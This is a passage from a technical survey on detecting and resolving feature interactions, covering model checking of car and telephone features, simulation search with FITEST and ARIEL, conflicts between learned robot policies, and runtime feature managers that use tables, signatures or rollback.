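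Comparing specifications in pairs can miss conflicts when features use up a shared resource. In an example from Fantechi and colleagues, any two of three features may fit in memory, while all three do not. The three phones that were each guaranteed 40% of a cell's capacity had the same problem. Checking triples would not solve it, because such a conflict can require any number of features. Engineers have to add up the demands of all the features that can be active together.

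Fantechi and colleagues also discuss a textbook example in which a program includes a line of code only if the customer selects the undo, logging and locking features. An error in that line affects only products with all three. They regard this as an ordinary programming error, which engineers can find by analysing the code with every feature switched on.

### Missing and mistaken specifications

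All these comparisons assume that the specifications exist and are correct. Calder and colleagues describe working telephone systems as "notoriously poorly documented". Researchers often had to reconstruct a specification by observing the system, which can reveal only the behaviour that occurs while they watch.

A specification may also leave out some of a feature's effects. Most specifications state what a feature changes but not what it leaves alone, a difficulty that logicians call the frame problem. Engineers miss side effects if they assume that a feature changes nothing else, but if they assume that it might change anything, they must treat every pair of features as a possible conflict.

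The metro rules contain an omission of this kind. If a passenger pulls the emergency handle at a station where there is danger, the emergency handle feature applies the brake, and the station danger feature closes the doors and makes the train leave. Under the rules, the two features produce the same result in either order, so the pair passes. A real train could not leave with its emergency brake on. The procedure misses this conflict because the rules omit the fact that the brake stops the train.

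Specifications can also be wrong. Before searching for interactions, du Bousquet's team tested the specification of each contest feature and found missing steps and an expected message that the feature never sent. Errors in a model can also produce false alarms. In *A Detection Method of Feature Interactions for Telecommunication Services Using New Execution Model*, Kawada, Shimokura and Ohta (2006) examined an international benchmark and found many reported interactions that do not occur. The model behind those reports did not properly represent the order in which a real telephone system processes events.

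## What does model checking the combined system add?

Comparing specifications can show that two features would conflict in a certain situation, but usually not whether the system can get into that situation. Model checking can answer this. An engineer builds a model of the features running together, and a program searches all of the model's reachable states for one that breaks a specified rule. If such a state exists, the program returns the steps that lead to it.

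### How the search works

A state records everything in the model that can change, such as each feature's current mode and the values of its inputs and outputs. A transition is a step from one state to another. Calder and Miller (2008), in *An automatic abstraction technique for verifying featured, parameterised systems*, use the standard definition, in which a model M = (S, S₀, R, L) has four parts:

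- S is a finite set of states.
- S₀ is the set of states in which the system can start.
- R is the set of transitions, each a pair of states.
- L gives the basic facts that are true in each state, such as "the brake request is above 40".

Parallel composition combines the models of several features into one. Suppose a collision avoidance feature can be off, ready or braking hard, and a second feature, which makes way for ambulances, can be off, ready or braking softly. Each state of the combined model is a pair of modes, one from each feature, so there are nine states.

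An invariant is a property that must hold in every reachable state. Here it could be "the two brake requests never differ by more than 30". The program checks it as follows:

1. Start with both features off.
2. Find every state that one transition can lead to, for every possible input.
3. Check the invariant in each new state.
4. Repeat from the new states until one breaks the invariant or no new ones appear.

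In this example, the driver switches both features on, and then the sensors detect an obstacle and a siren at once. One feature requests a braking force of 80 and the other requests 20, which breaks the invariant. This sequence of steps is a counterexample. If the model checker had explored every reachable state without finding a counterexample, it would have proved the invariant for the model.

Model checkers differ in how they combine components. SPIN, which Calder and Miller used for telephone networks, has the components take turns and tries every order. In the car models described below, both features react to the same inputs in one step.

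### From design diagrams to a model

Car engineers often design controllers in Stateflow, a graphical tool for MATLAB. They can generate the controller's code from a Stateflow diagram, so checking the diagram comes close to checking the program in the car. *Translating Models of Automotive Features in MATLAB's Stateflow to SMV*, by Juarez-Dominguez, Day and Fanson, describes a program that translates these diagrams for the model checker SMV.

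A Stateflow diagram consists of boxes for states and arrows for transitions. An arrow's label has the form event[condition]/action. For example, "siren[speed > 0]/brake = 20" would mean "if a siren sounds while the car is moving, request a braking force of 20". The translation has five main steps:

1. Turn each feature into a separate module.
2. Give every variable a finite range of values. Stateflow does not require one, so the program asks the engineer.
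3. Create a variable for each level of the diagram, since boxes can contain smaller boxes. Its value is the name of the active box.
4. Turn the arrows into "if" statements, in the order in which Stateflow would try them.
5. Run the modules side by side and give them their inputs at the same time.

Stateflow runs its parallel states one after another, starting with the highest on the page, so moving a state's box in the diagram can change what a feature does. According to Juarez-Dominguez and colleagues, most earlier translators ignored this order and treated Stateflow like Statecharts, a similar notation in which parallel states act at the same time. Their own translator reproduces the order as a series of small steps.

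A feature may therefore need several small steps to react to one set of inputs. The conflict check waits until both features have finished. For two features that request braking forces B₁ and B₂, the property is:

G (stable → ¬(both features request braking ∧ |B₁ − B₂| > 30))

The arrow means "implies", and "stable" is true when both features have finished reacting. The formula is the schema for immediate conflicts on one actuator, with the waiting condition added.

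### Showing each conflict once

A model checker normally stops at the first counterexample. Engineers need to see all the conflicts to choose a safe resolution, but a complete list of counterexamples would be far too long because the same conflict at two slightly different speeds produces two counterexamples.

Juarez Dominguez therefore wrote a tool called Alfie, which sorts counterexamples into equivalence classes and shows one from each. It works by changing the property after every run:

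1. Check the invariant, G(inv).
2. If there is a counterexample, write a formula c₁ that describes every run of the same kind.
3. Add the formula to the property as an exception, giving G(inv) ∨ c₁, where ∨ means "or".
4. Run the model checker again. Any new counterexample must be of a different kind, and it provides the next exception.
5. Stop when there are no more counterexamples.

Engineers can choose how finely to divide the counterexamples. The table shows the four levels and the results for lane guidance and the ambulance feature, which can steer in opposite directions.

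| Level | Counterexamples are in the same class if they have | Classes found |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The same final modes | 1 |
| 3 | The same initial and final modes | 1 |
| 2 | The same last transitions | 4 |
| 1 | The same path, ignoring loops | 9 |

Level 4 shows that lane guidance steers left while the ambulance feature pulls over to the right. Each feature can enter its steering mode by two transitions, which gives the four classes at level 2, and by three paths, which gives the nine at level 1. All nine describe the same conflict, so level 4 is probably enough for deciding which feature should take priority. The finer levels help engineers who want to change the features so that the conflict cannot arise.

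Level 3 added nothing in the case study because each feature had only one initial mode. Level 1 can also miss some distinct errors because it ignores loops. Juarez Dominguez accepted this because including even one example of each loop would have made the search much harder.

### Results for seven car features

No public set of car feature designs was available, so Juarez Dominguez created seven with the help of a mechatronics engineer. Some follow descriptions published by the car parts supplier TRW. The designers gave each feature its own goal and did not deliberately build in any conflicts.

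| Feature | Actuators | Basic modes | Possible combinations of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Throttle | 13 | 3.0 × 10¹⁴ |
| Collision avoidance | Brake | 9 | 4.2 × 10¹¹ |
| Lane guidance | Steering | 9 | 2.2 × 10¹¹ |
| Ambulance feature | All three | 8 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ |
| Parallel parking | All three | 12 | 7.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| Parking space centring | All three | 12 | 1.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Reversing assistance | Brake | 8 | 2.5 × 10⁹ |

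Seven features form 21 pairs. Two pairs needed no check, because one feature only steers, the other only brakes, and no rule covered that combination. Of the other 19 pairs, 6 had conflicts and 13 had none. Two of the six conflicted in two different ways, which makes eight results:

| Pair | Conflict | Classes at level 4 | Classes at level 1 | Time for level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane guidance, ambulance | Opposite steering | 1 | 9 | 5 minutes |
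| Space centring, ambulance | Opposite steering | 1 | 3 | 22 seconds |
| Cruise control, ambulance | Different throttle requests | 3 | 3 | 80 minutes |
| Cruise control, ambulance | Throttle against brake | 3 | 4 | 34 minutes |
| Cruise control, lane guidance | High throttle while steering | 3 | 3 | 11 minutes |
| Cruise control, collision avoidance | Throttle against brake | 3 | At least 15 | 231 hours |
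| Collision avoidance, ambulance | Hard against soft braking | 1 | At least 44 | 158 hours |
| Collision avoidance, ambulance | Brake against throttle | 1 | At least 33 | 281 hours |

Some of these conflicts are easy to guess, such as cruise control accelerating while collision avoidance brakes. But an engineer listing dangerous scenarios by hand might not think of an ambulance approaching while the car is centring itself in a parking space.

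A feature that shares many actuators does not necessarily have many conflicts. The ambulance feature commands all three actuators and appears in four of the six conflicting pairs. The two parking features also command all three, but only one of them conflicts with any other feature. The parking features are probably active when most other features are not.

All the searches at levels 2 to 4 finished within about nine minutes. At level 1, three searches ran out of memory on a computer with 32 GB, so their results are incomplete. This affects only the number of different paths, because the coarser levels had already found every combination of final modes that breaks the rules.

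The long run times came from the length of the property, not the number of states. Collision avoidance and the ambulance feature together had 2.6 billion reachable states, the fewest of the six pairs. Lane guidance and the ambulance feature had 4.4 trillion, yet that search took only five minutes. The property was long because collision avoidance responds to several levels of threat, which can occur in many orders, and each new path adds another exception to the formula.

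Juarez Dominguez reduced this problem by splitting the search. If a search takes more than an hour, Alfie chooses a transition or mode that appears in about half of the counterexamples found so far, then searches separately for counterexamples with and without it. Each search needs only the exceptions that apply to it, and Alfie can split it again if necessary. For the conflict between hard and soft braking, the model checker without splitting found 20 classes before running out of memory, and with six splits it found 44.

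### State explosion

The number of combined states grows exponentially with the number of components, a problem known as state explosion. If each feature has 10 modes, two features have 100 combinations and seven have 10 million. A variable such as a speed from 0 to 100 multiplies the total by 101, and two such variables multiply it by more than 10,000. Parking space centring has only 12 basic modes but 1.9 × 10¹⁹ possible combinations of values. Examining them all at a billion per second would take about 600 years.

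There are several ways to reduce the work:

- **Symbolic model checking** handles whole sets of states at once. A short formula such as "speed is above 50" can stand for billions of states. SMV works this way, which is why it could search trillions of states in seconds.
- **Symmetry reduction** uses the fact that many systems contain identical components, as Donaldson and Miller point out. If five phones are interchangeable, up to 5! = 120 states differ only in which phone is which, and the program needs to check only one of them.
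- **Partial order reduction** avoids trying different orders of steps that do not affect each other.
- **Abstraction** replaces part of the model with something simpler.

Calder and Miller's telephone study shows how much abstraction can help. In their model, user 0 has a screening feature that rejects calls from user 1, so user 1 should never be connected to user 0. They added a second feature belonging to another user and checked whether this property still held.

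| Second feature | Four users | Five users | Any number of users, with abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward all calls | 163,000 states, 5 seconds | 15.2 million states, 22 minutes | 720,000 states, 33 seconds |
| Forward when busy | 401,000 states, 15 seconds | Out of memory | 1.4 million states, 61 seconds |
| Screen outgoing calls | 396,000 states, 16 seconds | Out of memory | 1.3 million states, 58 seconds |

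In the first row, adding one user multiplied the number of states by 93. In the other two rows, adding one user used up the computer's 3 GB of memory. Even a successful check of five users would prove nothing about a network with six.

For the last column, Calder and Miller kept the users involved in the property and the two features, and replaced everyone else with a single component that can do anything the replaced users could do to the remaining ones, at any time. They proved that if the property holds in this abstract model, it holds for a network of any size. They obtained similar results for email systems with any number of clients in *Generalising Feature Interactions in Email*.

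The proof applies only if each user's program treats all other users alike, so a program cannot contain a special rule for user 42. The proof also excludes some features, such as one that calls back when a busy line becomes free, because users outside the model could change a stored request in ways that the single component does not reproduce.

A failed check is harder to interpret than a successful one because the extra component may do things that no real group of users would do, so the conflict may be a false alarm. Engineers can then check the small model without abstraction. If the property fails there too, it fails in every larger network.

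None of the feature pairs in the table conflict. The figures therefore measure how much computation it takes to prove that a pair is free of conflict, not how well the method finds conflicts. Full model checking used to be rare. Of ten approaches that Calder and colleagues list as combining properties with models of behaviour, only one achieved it. The others relied on simulation, random tests or restricted searches, or used no automated reasoning.

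### Checking every combination at once

Many programs let customers choose their features, so engineers have to check many combinations, up to 2ⁿ for *n* optional features. In *Feature-Aware Verification*, Apel, Speidel and colleagues (2011) studied an email client whose 10 features could be combined in 40 valid ways. They checked the C code directly, so they did not need to build a separate model of each feature.

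Each feature was specified without reference to features developed independently of it. For example, the encryption feature's specification requires that an email that arrives encrypted not leave unencrypted. Suppose one person sends an encrypted email to a second, whose client automatically forwards it to a third. If the second person's client does not have the third person's encryption key, it forwards the message as plain text. The model checker finds this violation even though the specification does not mention forwarding.

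The search found all nine interactions that earlier work had documented for the client, as well as a new one. In the new interaction, a client decrypts and forwards emails, but the recipient of a forwarded email may be unable to decrypt it.

Apel and colleagues compared checking each of the 40 versions separately to checking one program that contains all the features, each with its own switch. In the combined program, the model checker treats the switch settings as unknown, so it covers every valid combination, including those of three or more features.

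Checking the single program was about ten times faster for proving that an interaction never occurs, because the model checker did not repeat work on code that the versions share. Checking versions separately was 10 to 100 times faster for finding an interaction that did exist, because the search can stop at the first faulty version and some interactions occurred in many of the 40 versions. Apel and colleagues therefore suggest checking individual versions early in development, when there are many faults to find, and the single program later.

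### Finding interactions nobody expected

The ultimate aim is to find interactions nobody has predicted, but most of the experiments that Calder and colleagues reviewed used known ones. They cite some exceptions. Entrants in the two detection contests found unexpected interactions, and Holzmann and Smith used SPIN to verify parts of a commercial telephone system, Lucent's PathStar access server.

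The later studies are somewhat more encouraging. The email study mostly confirmed known interactions but also found a new one. The car study started without a list of known conflicts. However, the same researcher created the features and chose the thresholds, and none of the designs came from a production car.

### What a proof covers

A successful check proves that the model satisfies the listed properties under the assumed conditions. It doesn't cover behavior of the real system that the model leaves out, properties that engineers didn't list, or conditions outside the assumptions.

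The model may leave out behaviour that matters. The car designs did not include failure modes, such as what a feature does when a sensor stops working. Checking the program's code, as in the email study, avoids differences between the design and the code but does not cover faulty hardware. Learned policies usually have no design model to translate, so checking them requires other methods.

The properties may be incomplete. The car study did not check temporal conflicts, so it would miss a case where one feature requests full throttle just after another has braked hard. It also had no rule for braking while steering, although hard braking in a sharp turn can make a car skid. The 13 pairs without conflicts are therefore free only of the immediate conflicts that the properties cover.

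Juarez Dominguez placed no restrictions on the car's motion, so the sensor readings can change in any way from one step to the next. The result for the 13 pairs therefore holds however the car moves, but some of the reported conflicts may depend on impossible sequences of readings, such as an imminent collision becoming a mild threat in the next step. Engineers could rule out such sequences, but many of the restrictions would apply only to particular features, so these would need revising whenever the set of features changed.

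Wrong restrictions can also hide real conflicts. The email study checked only the client, using a function that triggered a chosen set of events. Its proofs do not cover interactions involving the mail server or events the function never triggers.

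## Can simulation find conflicts without seeing inside the controllers?

Simulation only requires features that run, whereas model checking requires a description of how each feature works. Engineers connect the features to a simulated car and road, start a scenario and check whether the car breaks a safety rule. They can test a neural network this way as easily as a hand-written program. The hard part is choosing the scenarios, because there are far too many to try them all and most are harmless.

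*Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search* (Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues, 2018) describes FITEST, a program that searches for scenarios in which a car's features conflict. FITEST treats the features as black boxes, using the commands they send but not their code, although it needs access to the arbiter's code. Because it runs the whole system, it can find conflicts among any number of features, not just pairs.

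### The system under test

The researchers tested SafeDrive, a partly self-driving system from the company IEE. It has four features, and each safety requirement belongs to one of them:

| Feature | Actuators | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Brake, throttle, steering | Keep a safe distance from the car ahead |
| Traffic sign recognition | Brake, throttle, steering | Stop at stop signs and obey speed limits |
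| Pedestrian protection | Brake, throttle | Do not hit pedestrians |
| Emergency braking | Brake, throttle | Do not hit other cars |

At every time step, the arbiter decides which feature's command reaches each actuator. If cruise control accelerates while pedestrian protection brakes, braking should clearly win, but the right choice in other conflicts depends on the situation. Suppose a traffic light is about to turn red and the car ahead speeds up to get through. Cruise control accelerates to follow it, while traffic sign recognition brakes. Braking is right only if the car can stop safely, which depends on its speed, the weather and the distance to the car behind.

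IEE's engineers had written rules for the conflicts they knew about, and FITEST tests whether these rules keep the car safe. A scenario is a list of numbers that gives the starting positions and speeds of the two cars and a pedestrian, the pedestrian's direction, the position of a traffic sign and one of ten fog levels.

### Scoring a scenario

FITEST measures how close each scenario comes to an interaction failure, using three distances:

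- The branch distance (BD) measures how far the arbiter was from running a particular branch of its code, such as the rule that gives cruise control priority. It is 0 when the branch runs.
- The unsafe overriding distance (UOD) is 0 when the arbiter replaces a feature's command with a less safe one, such as weaker braking or stronger acceleration. If the arbiter brakes harder than the feature requested, the distance is the difference between the two commands.
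- The failure distance (FD) measures how far the car was from breaking a requirement. For pedestrian protection, it is the distance between the car and the pedestrian.

These distances have different units, so FITEST converts each distance *d* to *d*/(*d* + 1), which is always between 0 and 1. It then calculates a score at every time step for each combination of a branch and a requirement:

| Situation | Score | Range |
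|---|---|---|
| The branch has not run | BD + 2 | 2 to 3 |
| The branch has run, without an unsafe override | UOD + 1 | 1 to 2 |
| The branch has run, with an unsafe override | FD | 0 to 1 |

For example, take the branch that gives cruise control priority and the requirement not to hit pedestrians. With invented numbers, a run might go like this:

| Event | Score |
|---|---|
| The arbiter is using another rule, and the branch distance is 1 | 1/2 + 2 = 2.5 |
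| Cruise control gets priority and brakes at 30%, while pedestrian protection requests 26% | 4/5 + 1 = 1.8 |
| Cruise control stops braking, while pedestrian protection requests 80% and the pedestrian is 3 metres away | 3/4 = 0.75 |

If the pedestrian then steps clear, the scenario scores 0.75, its lowest value. FITEST might next try a slightly slower pedestrian. If the car hits this pedestrian while the arbiter is still ignoring the braking request, the score is 0.

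The published formula also gives an unsafe overriding distance of 0 when the arbiter's command equals the feature's. A score of 0 can therefore occur without an override, and the researchers used a separate test to count failures.

The search works as follows:

1. Create a varied set of random scenarios, one for each combination of a branch and a requirement.
2. Simulate them and calculate their scores.
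3. Save any scenario that scores 0 and stop searching for that combination.
4. For each remaining combination, keep the scenario with the lowest score.
5. Mix these scenarios in pairs, change some of their numbers slightly and return to step 2.

Step 4 keeps the number of scenarios small because a single simulation can take a few minutes. An earlier algorithm that kept 50 scenarios at a time needed more than 24 hours for ten rounds.

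### The run-alone test

A simulated crash may be the fault of a single feature. To rule this out, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues took the feature responsible for meeting each requirement and ran it alone on the same scenario. They counted an interaction failure only if the feature met the requirement alone but the full system broke it. For example, the features have interacted if the full system hits a pedestrian but pedestrian protection alone stops in time.

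This test can mislead because the same starting conditions do not guarantee the same emergency. Cruise control affects when the car reaches the pedestrian. Without it, the car may arrive earlier or later, and pedestrian protection may pass only because nobody is in the way. A crash with both controllers running would then be counted as an interaction, even if pedestrian protection alone could not have prevented it in the same situation.

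### What the search found

IEE had developed two versions of SafeDrive with the same features but different arbiters. The researchers searched each version with three kinds of guidance. They ran each search 20 times for 12 hours, which took 60 days of computing in total. The table shows the average number of interaction failures per run:

| Guidance | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All three distances | 5.9 | 7.2 |
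| Branch and failure distances | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Branch distance only | 0.4 | 1.8 |

Every search ran all branches of the arbiter's code, so full branch coverage, a common goal in software testing, was a poor sign that the arbiter was safe. A rule can run many times in harmless situations before it causes a crash. The first two rows differ only in the unsafe overriding distance, so it accounts for the improvement. The advantage became clear after about three hours, and the results levelled off after ten.

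The researchers showed IEE's engineers four randomly chosen failures, each with videos of the full system and of the responsible feature alone. The engineers agreed that all four were feature interactions, said they had not known about them and suggested changes to the arbiter that would prevent them. This is good evidence that the method finds real design faults, although four failures are a small sample and nobody reproduced them in a real car.

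### Repairing the arbiter automatically

Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues later repaired such faults with a program called ARIEL (*Automated Repair of Feature Interaction Failures in Automated Driving Systems*, 2020). They used two industrial systems with the same four features. Each system's arbiter had 204 rules, which the system checked in a fixed order to decide which feature to activate.

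In one failure, the car followed a faster car past a 50 km/h sign without slowing, because the cruise control rule came before the speed limit rule. ARIEL swapped the order of the two rules. It also made the speed limit rule apply further from the sign, so that the car had time to brake.

ARIEL repeats three steps until all tests pass:

1. Estimate which conditions in the rules probably caused the failures.
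2. Choose one of the more suspicious conditions and change a threshold, an operator or the order of the rules.
3. Run all the tests again, and discard the new version if a saved one is better.

For the first step, ARIEL scores each rule by the failures that occurred while it was active, giving more weight to severe failures. Suppose one test fails with severity 0.8 under rule A and another with severity 0.2 under rule B, and every test uses both rules at some point. A standard formula gives both rules a suspicion score of 0.5, so it doesn't distinguish them. ARIEL's formula gives A a score of 0.4 and B a score of 0.1, so it will probably change A first.

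One system failed four of its nine tests, and the other failed two of seven. ARIEL repaired every failure in all 20 runs on each system, averaging 5 hours on the first and 11 on the second. A random search that could make several changes at once repaired every failure in 12 of 20 runs on the first system and 5 of 20 on the second. A standard genetic algorithm never repaired them all, because it had to test so many candidates that it completed at most two rounds in 16 hours.

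When the researchers asked IEE's engineers to fix the same failures, the engineers nearly always suggested adding a rule. They preferred ARIEL's repairs, which kept the number of rules the same, and said they could not have found them by hand. But ARIEL cannot repair an arbiter that lacks a necessary rule.

Passing nine tests is also weak evidence that a repaired arbiter is safe. These tests covered every branch, but the FITEST searches that found few failures also covered every branch. Engineers would need to search the repaired system again for new conflicts.

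Changing the order of the rules may not be enough either. *Investigating and Coordinating Safety-critical Feature Interactions in Automotive Systems Using Simulation* (2017) reports that giving one feature priority over another can fail to prevent dangerous behaviour. In its simulations, the features had to coordinate through a physical variable involved in the interaction. ARIEL cannot produce such a solution because its rules only choose between features.

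### Learned policies that share a robot hand

Researchers have made similar comparisons with learned policies. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DexCompose*, trained eight policies separately for one simulated robot hand. Four hold an object, such as a ball or a mug, and four operate something, such as a door or a light switch. All eight command the same 28 values, 6 for the wrist and 22 for the finger joints.

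The holding policies always succeeded alone, and the others succeeded in 82% to 100% of attempts. To combine two policies, the researchers had the hand pick up an object, then held its fingers still while the second policy controlled everything else. About 92% of these attempts would have succeeded if combining the policies had no effect, but only 3.1% did, and the hand usually lost the object. The policies couldn't send the fingers different commands while the fingers were held still, so the second policy probably shook the object loose by moving the wrist.

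Huang and colleagues also measured which fingers a grasp needs without looking inside the policy. They restored a saved grasp, slowly opened some fingers and checked whether the object stayed near the palm. They repeated this 100 times for each combination of fingers. The second policy could then use the spare fingers, and with additional trained corrections the success rate rose to 77.4%.

### Learned skills that run one after another

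Learned skills can also conflict when they take turns. In *VLAs Execute, Code Recovers*, Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026) studied a simulated robot arm controlled by π0.5, a neural network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. They tested 64 pairs of skills, such as opening a drawer and then pushing a plate, and ran each pair from ten saved states.

| How the second skill started | Success rate |
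|---|---|
| Alone, from its normal starting position | 98.0% |
| Directly after the first skill | 14.2% |
| After the arm returned to its starting position | 82.8% |
| The same, with objects left by the first skill hidden from the camera | 84.5% |
| The same, with those objects physically put back | 92.8% |

Most of the failures came from the arm's position. Most of the rest came from objects in the arm's way, not from a confusing image. For example, the arm hit the open drawer in all ten attempts to push the plate, even when the drawer was invisible to the camera.

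Zhang and colleagues used the same saved states and random noise in each comparison after the first skill had finished. This avoids the weakness in the run-alone test because the second skill faces the same situation each time, except for the one thing they changed.

They then predicted collisions from each skill's behaviour alone. They divided the space around the robot into 1 cm cubes and recorded which ones the arm passed through in 37 to 89 successful runs. If the arm passed through a cube in 40% of runs, that cube got a value of 0.4. They estimated how likely the arm was to hit an object by adding up the values of all the cubes the object occupied.

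This measure predicted collisions with an AUROC of 0.946. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen case with a collision gets a higher score than one without, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The predictions were better for drawers (0.986) than for loose objects (0.847).

In effect, the researchers measured a specification that nobody had written. They needed only one set of runs per skill, so 20 skills would require 20 sets. Testing the skills in pairs would require 380 combinations, because the order matters. However, the method works only if a skill repeats much the same movement each time, and the researchers tested only one network in one simulated kitchen.

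### Components that cannot run alone

Many driving systems are chains of modules. Perception finds the objects around the car, prediction estimates where they will go, planning chooses a path and control follows it. Engineers cannot run the planning module alone to see whether it would have avoided a crash, because it needs the output of the other modules.

*MoDitector* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) instead evaluates each module based on the information it received. The planning module is at fault if its path runs into an object at the object's predicted position. If the prediction was wrong and the path avoided the predicted position, the planning module is not at fault. The method attributes a crash to a module only if that module made errors shortly before the crash and the other modules did not.

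The researchers ran two earlier search programs for six hours each on Pylot, an open-source driving system. They could not trace the failure to a single module in 47 of the 98 failures from one program and 190 of the 265 from the other, usually because several modules had made errors. Their own program, which searched for failures with a single cause, found 216.7 of them on average, compared with 79.0 for the best alternative.

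Wang and colleagues set aside failures that involve several modules because developers find them hard to repair. This makes their method poorly suited to finding interactions, since those failures are the most likely to involve one. The method would also set aside a crash in which every module worked correctly. Modules can compensate for each other's mistakes, too. When the researchers added moderate random errors to one module's output, the car failed in only 6% to 17% of runs on average, depending on the module.

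In *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) look for the cause of a failure in a recording, without rerunning the simulation. In one example from the Apollo driving system, a car failed to overtake a nearly stationary vehicle. The planning module had worked properly, but a faulty filter in the prediction module had made it seem that the other vehicle would block the way. For real bugs, the faulty code class was among the method's first five suggestions 77.8% of the time.

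This method needs source code and design documents, which do not explain a trained network's behaviour. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) notes that many other debugging techniques need access to separate modules, which a single network that turns images into steering commands does not have.

### Using FITEST with learned controllers

Black-box testing carries over well to learned controllers. It is the most common way to test complete driving systems, with a usage rate of 90.24% in a survey reported in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025). Mobile network engineers can also test xApps on a digital twin, a simulated copy of a network.

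FITEST also needs a readable arbiter. If the arbiter is a neural network, it has no rules that correspond to branches, so the branch distance helps little. The unsafe overriding distance still works because it only compares commands, but engineers must know which command is safer. This is usually clear for braking but less clear for a radio's transmission power, since more power may improve one user's signal and interfere with another's.

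The run-alone test assumes that a scenario gives the same result every time. The policies in *DexCompose* start from random noise when they choose actions, so their results can vary. If a policy running alone hits the pedestrian in one out of ten runs, a single run will miss this nine times out of ten. Simulators can also vary, so *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) repeats failed driving tests several times and in two simulators. Engineers can hold the random noise constant, as Zhang and colleagues did, or compare failure rates over many runs. Even a long series without failures only limits how high the failure rate is likely to be.

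Finally, the run-alone test assumes that one feature is responsible for each requirement. In a mobile network, several xApps may affect the rate of dropped calls, so engineers may not know which one to run alone. They could instead remove each xApp in turn to see whether the problem disappears. If removing either of two xApps solves it, the two cause it together, but the engineers still have to decide which one to change.

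## How do runtime monitors detect and settle conflicts?

Engineers apply the methods described so far before the features go into service. A runtime monitor checks the system while it is running, so it can catch a conflict between features that nobody has tested together. Because the system must still carry out some command straight away when the monitor detects a conflict, most designs combine the monitor with an arbiter.

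### Why telephone companies turned to run time

Experienced designers used to handle interactions by hand, when there were few features and the company that made the exchange usually wrote them. Then competing companies began to supply features and keep the details secret. Reiff-Marganiec (2002) points out in *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions in Evolving Telecommunications Systems* that an operator might then first encounter a feature when a call used it. Engineers also could not safely change the old software in the exchanges, but they knew which messages went in and out.

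Runtime methods act on the messages between the features and the telephone lines. An arbiter, which telephone engineers call a feature manager, receives every message first and can delay or block it, so neither the old software nor a competitor's feature has to change.

A monitor can detect conflicts without an arbiter. *Online Detection of Feature Interactions of CPL Services*, by Wang, Xu and Reiff-Marganiec, describes such a monitor for an internet telephony service in which users write short scripts to control their calls. The monitor lists the connections that each script allows or forbids and compares them with the connection that the live messages set up. In the earlier conflict between A's screening and B's forwarding, the connection from A to C is both forbidden and in progress, so the monitor reports a conflict even though A's screening never reacts to the call. However, the monitor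 has to read the scripts, and competing telephone companies would not have supplied the equivalent for their own features.

### Tables and recorded signatures

Runtime designs differ mainly in the information they need before a call begins:

| Design | Information needed in advance | Work needed for a new feature |
|---|---|---|
| Tables | Which pairs conflict and what to do about it | Compare it with every existing feature |
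| Recorded signatures | How each feature behaves alone | Record it once |
| Rollback | What the messages mean | None, unless it needs a new rule |
| Negotiating agents | Which goals each feature has and when they clash | Write an agent for it |

Among the table-based designs that Calder and colleagues review, Homayoon and Sing's manager checks the state of one feature and then looks up whether a second may start. Cain's manager passes an event only to features that the table lists as compatible. A lookup is quick, and people can choose each entry carefully. Calder and colleagues found that methods with advance knowledge of the features gave the best resolutions.

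The tables are hard to maintain, though, because the number of pairs grows quickly as features are added. Whoever fills in an entry must also understand both features, which is impossible if their suppliers keep the details secret. A wrong entry either lets two conflicting features run at the same time or blocks a harmless one.

Tsang and Magill ran each feature alone in a closed test network and stored a single recording of its behaviour as a "signature". The manager then used these signatures during live calls to detect and resolve interactions. This method requires no source code, and engineers can even treat all the old software in an exchange as a single feature and record that.

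A recording shows only what happened during the test, so it could miss behaviour that a feature exhibits only at weekends. Reiff-Marganiec adds that a closed test network is not always practical, and that an operator cannot record features at another exchange that may later take part in the same call.

### Trying the alternatives and rolling back

Marples and Magill designed a manager that needs no tables or recordings. It takes it as a sign of an interaction when several features respond to the same event, or when one feature's response triggers another feature. Call waiting and call forwarding conflict in the first way, because both respond to the same incoming call.

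The manager then tries out the possible responses before it sends anything to the phones. Each feature runs inside a wrapper, or "cocoon", that can save its state and restore it later. As Reiff-Marganiec describes it, the procedure works like this:

1. Send the event to every feature and collect the answers.
2. Choose one answer and send it back to the features, in case it sets off another.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are no more answers, and store the resulting sequence of messages.
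4. Roll the features back to an earlier state and try a different choice.
5. When no choices remain, select one of the stored sequences.
6. Commit to it by putting the features in the matching states and sending the messages to the phones.

Marples left step 5 to a human operator and stored each decision for reuse when the same conflict recurred. Reiff-Marganiec replaced the operator with a set of rules. He also let the manager mix messages from different features in any order, as long as each feature's messages stayed in sequence.

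In one worked example, a subscriber has four features: Teenline, reverse charging, split billing and incoming call screening. Someone dials during homework hours, and Teenline treats the digits as a wrong PIN.

1. The manager sends the event "dial" to all four features. Teenline answers with a "wrong PIN" announcement, reverse charging with an instruction to charge the person called, and split billing with an instruction to share the cost. Screening does not answer.
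2. The manager tries every selection and order of the three answers. This gives 15 different sequences: 6 with all three messages, 6 with two and 3 with one.
3. A rule forbids any sequence that contains both billing instructions, because they contradict each other. This leaves 7 sequences.
4. Another rule keeps the sequences that satisfy the most features. This leaves 4, each with the announcement and one billing instruction.
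5. If reverse charging has priority over split billing, 2 sequences remain. They differ only in the order of the messages, so the manager takes the first.

A wrong PIN should stop the call and leave nothing to charge for, yet the manager still sends a billing instruction. The rule in step 4 counts the features whose actions are allowed but doesn't check whether those actions still make sense.

The order in which the rules are applied also matters. When Reiff-Marganiec applied weighted priorities without first removing the contradictions, this selection rule discarded all the acceptable solutions and left only sequences that contained both billing instructions.

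In a test of 105 pairs of features belonging to one subscriber, four rules about contradictory messages resolved every such conflict the manager detected. But Reiff-Marganiec wrote these rules after analysing how the same features behaved together, so they might not be enough for unfamiliar features. There is no general way to check that a set of rules is complete, and if a rule is missing, the manager may choose a harmful sequence. The method also lets both features proceed when the result would only surprise the user.

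### What rollback costs and what it cannot undo

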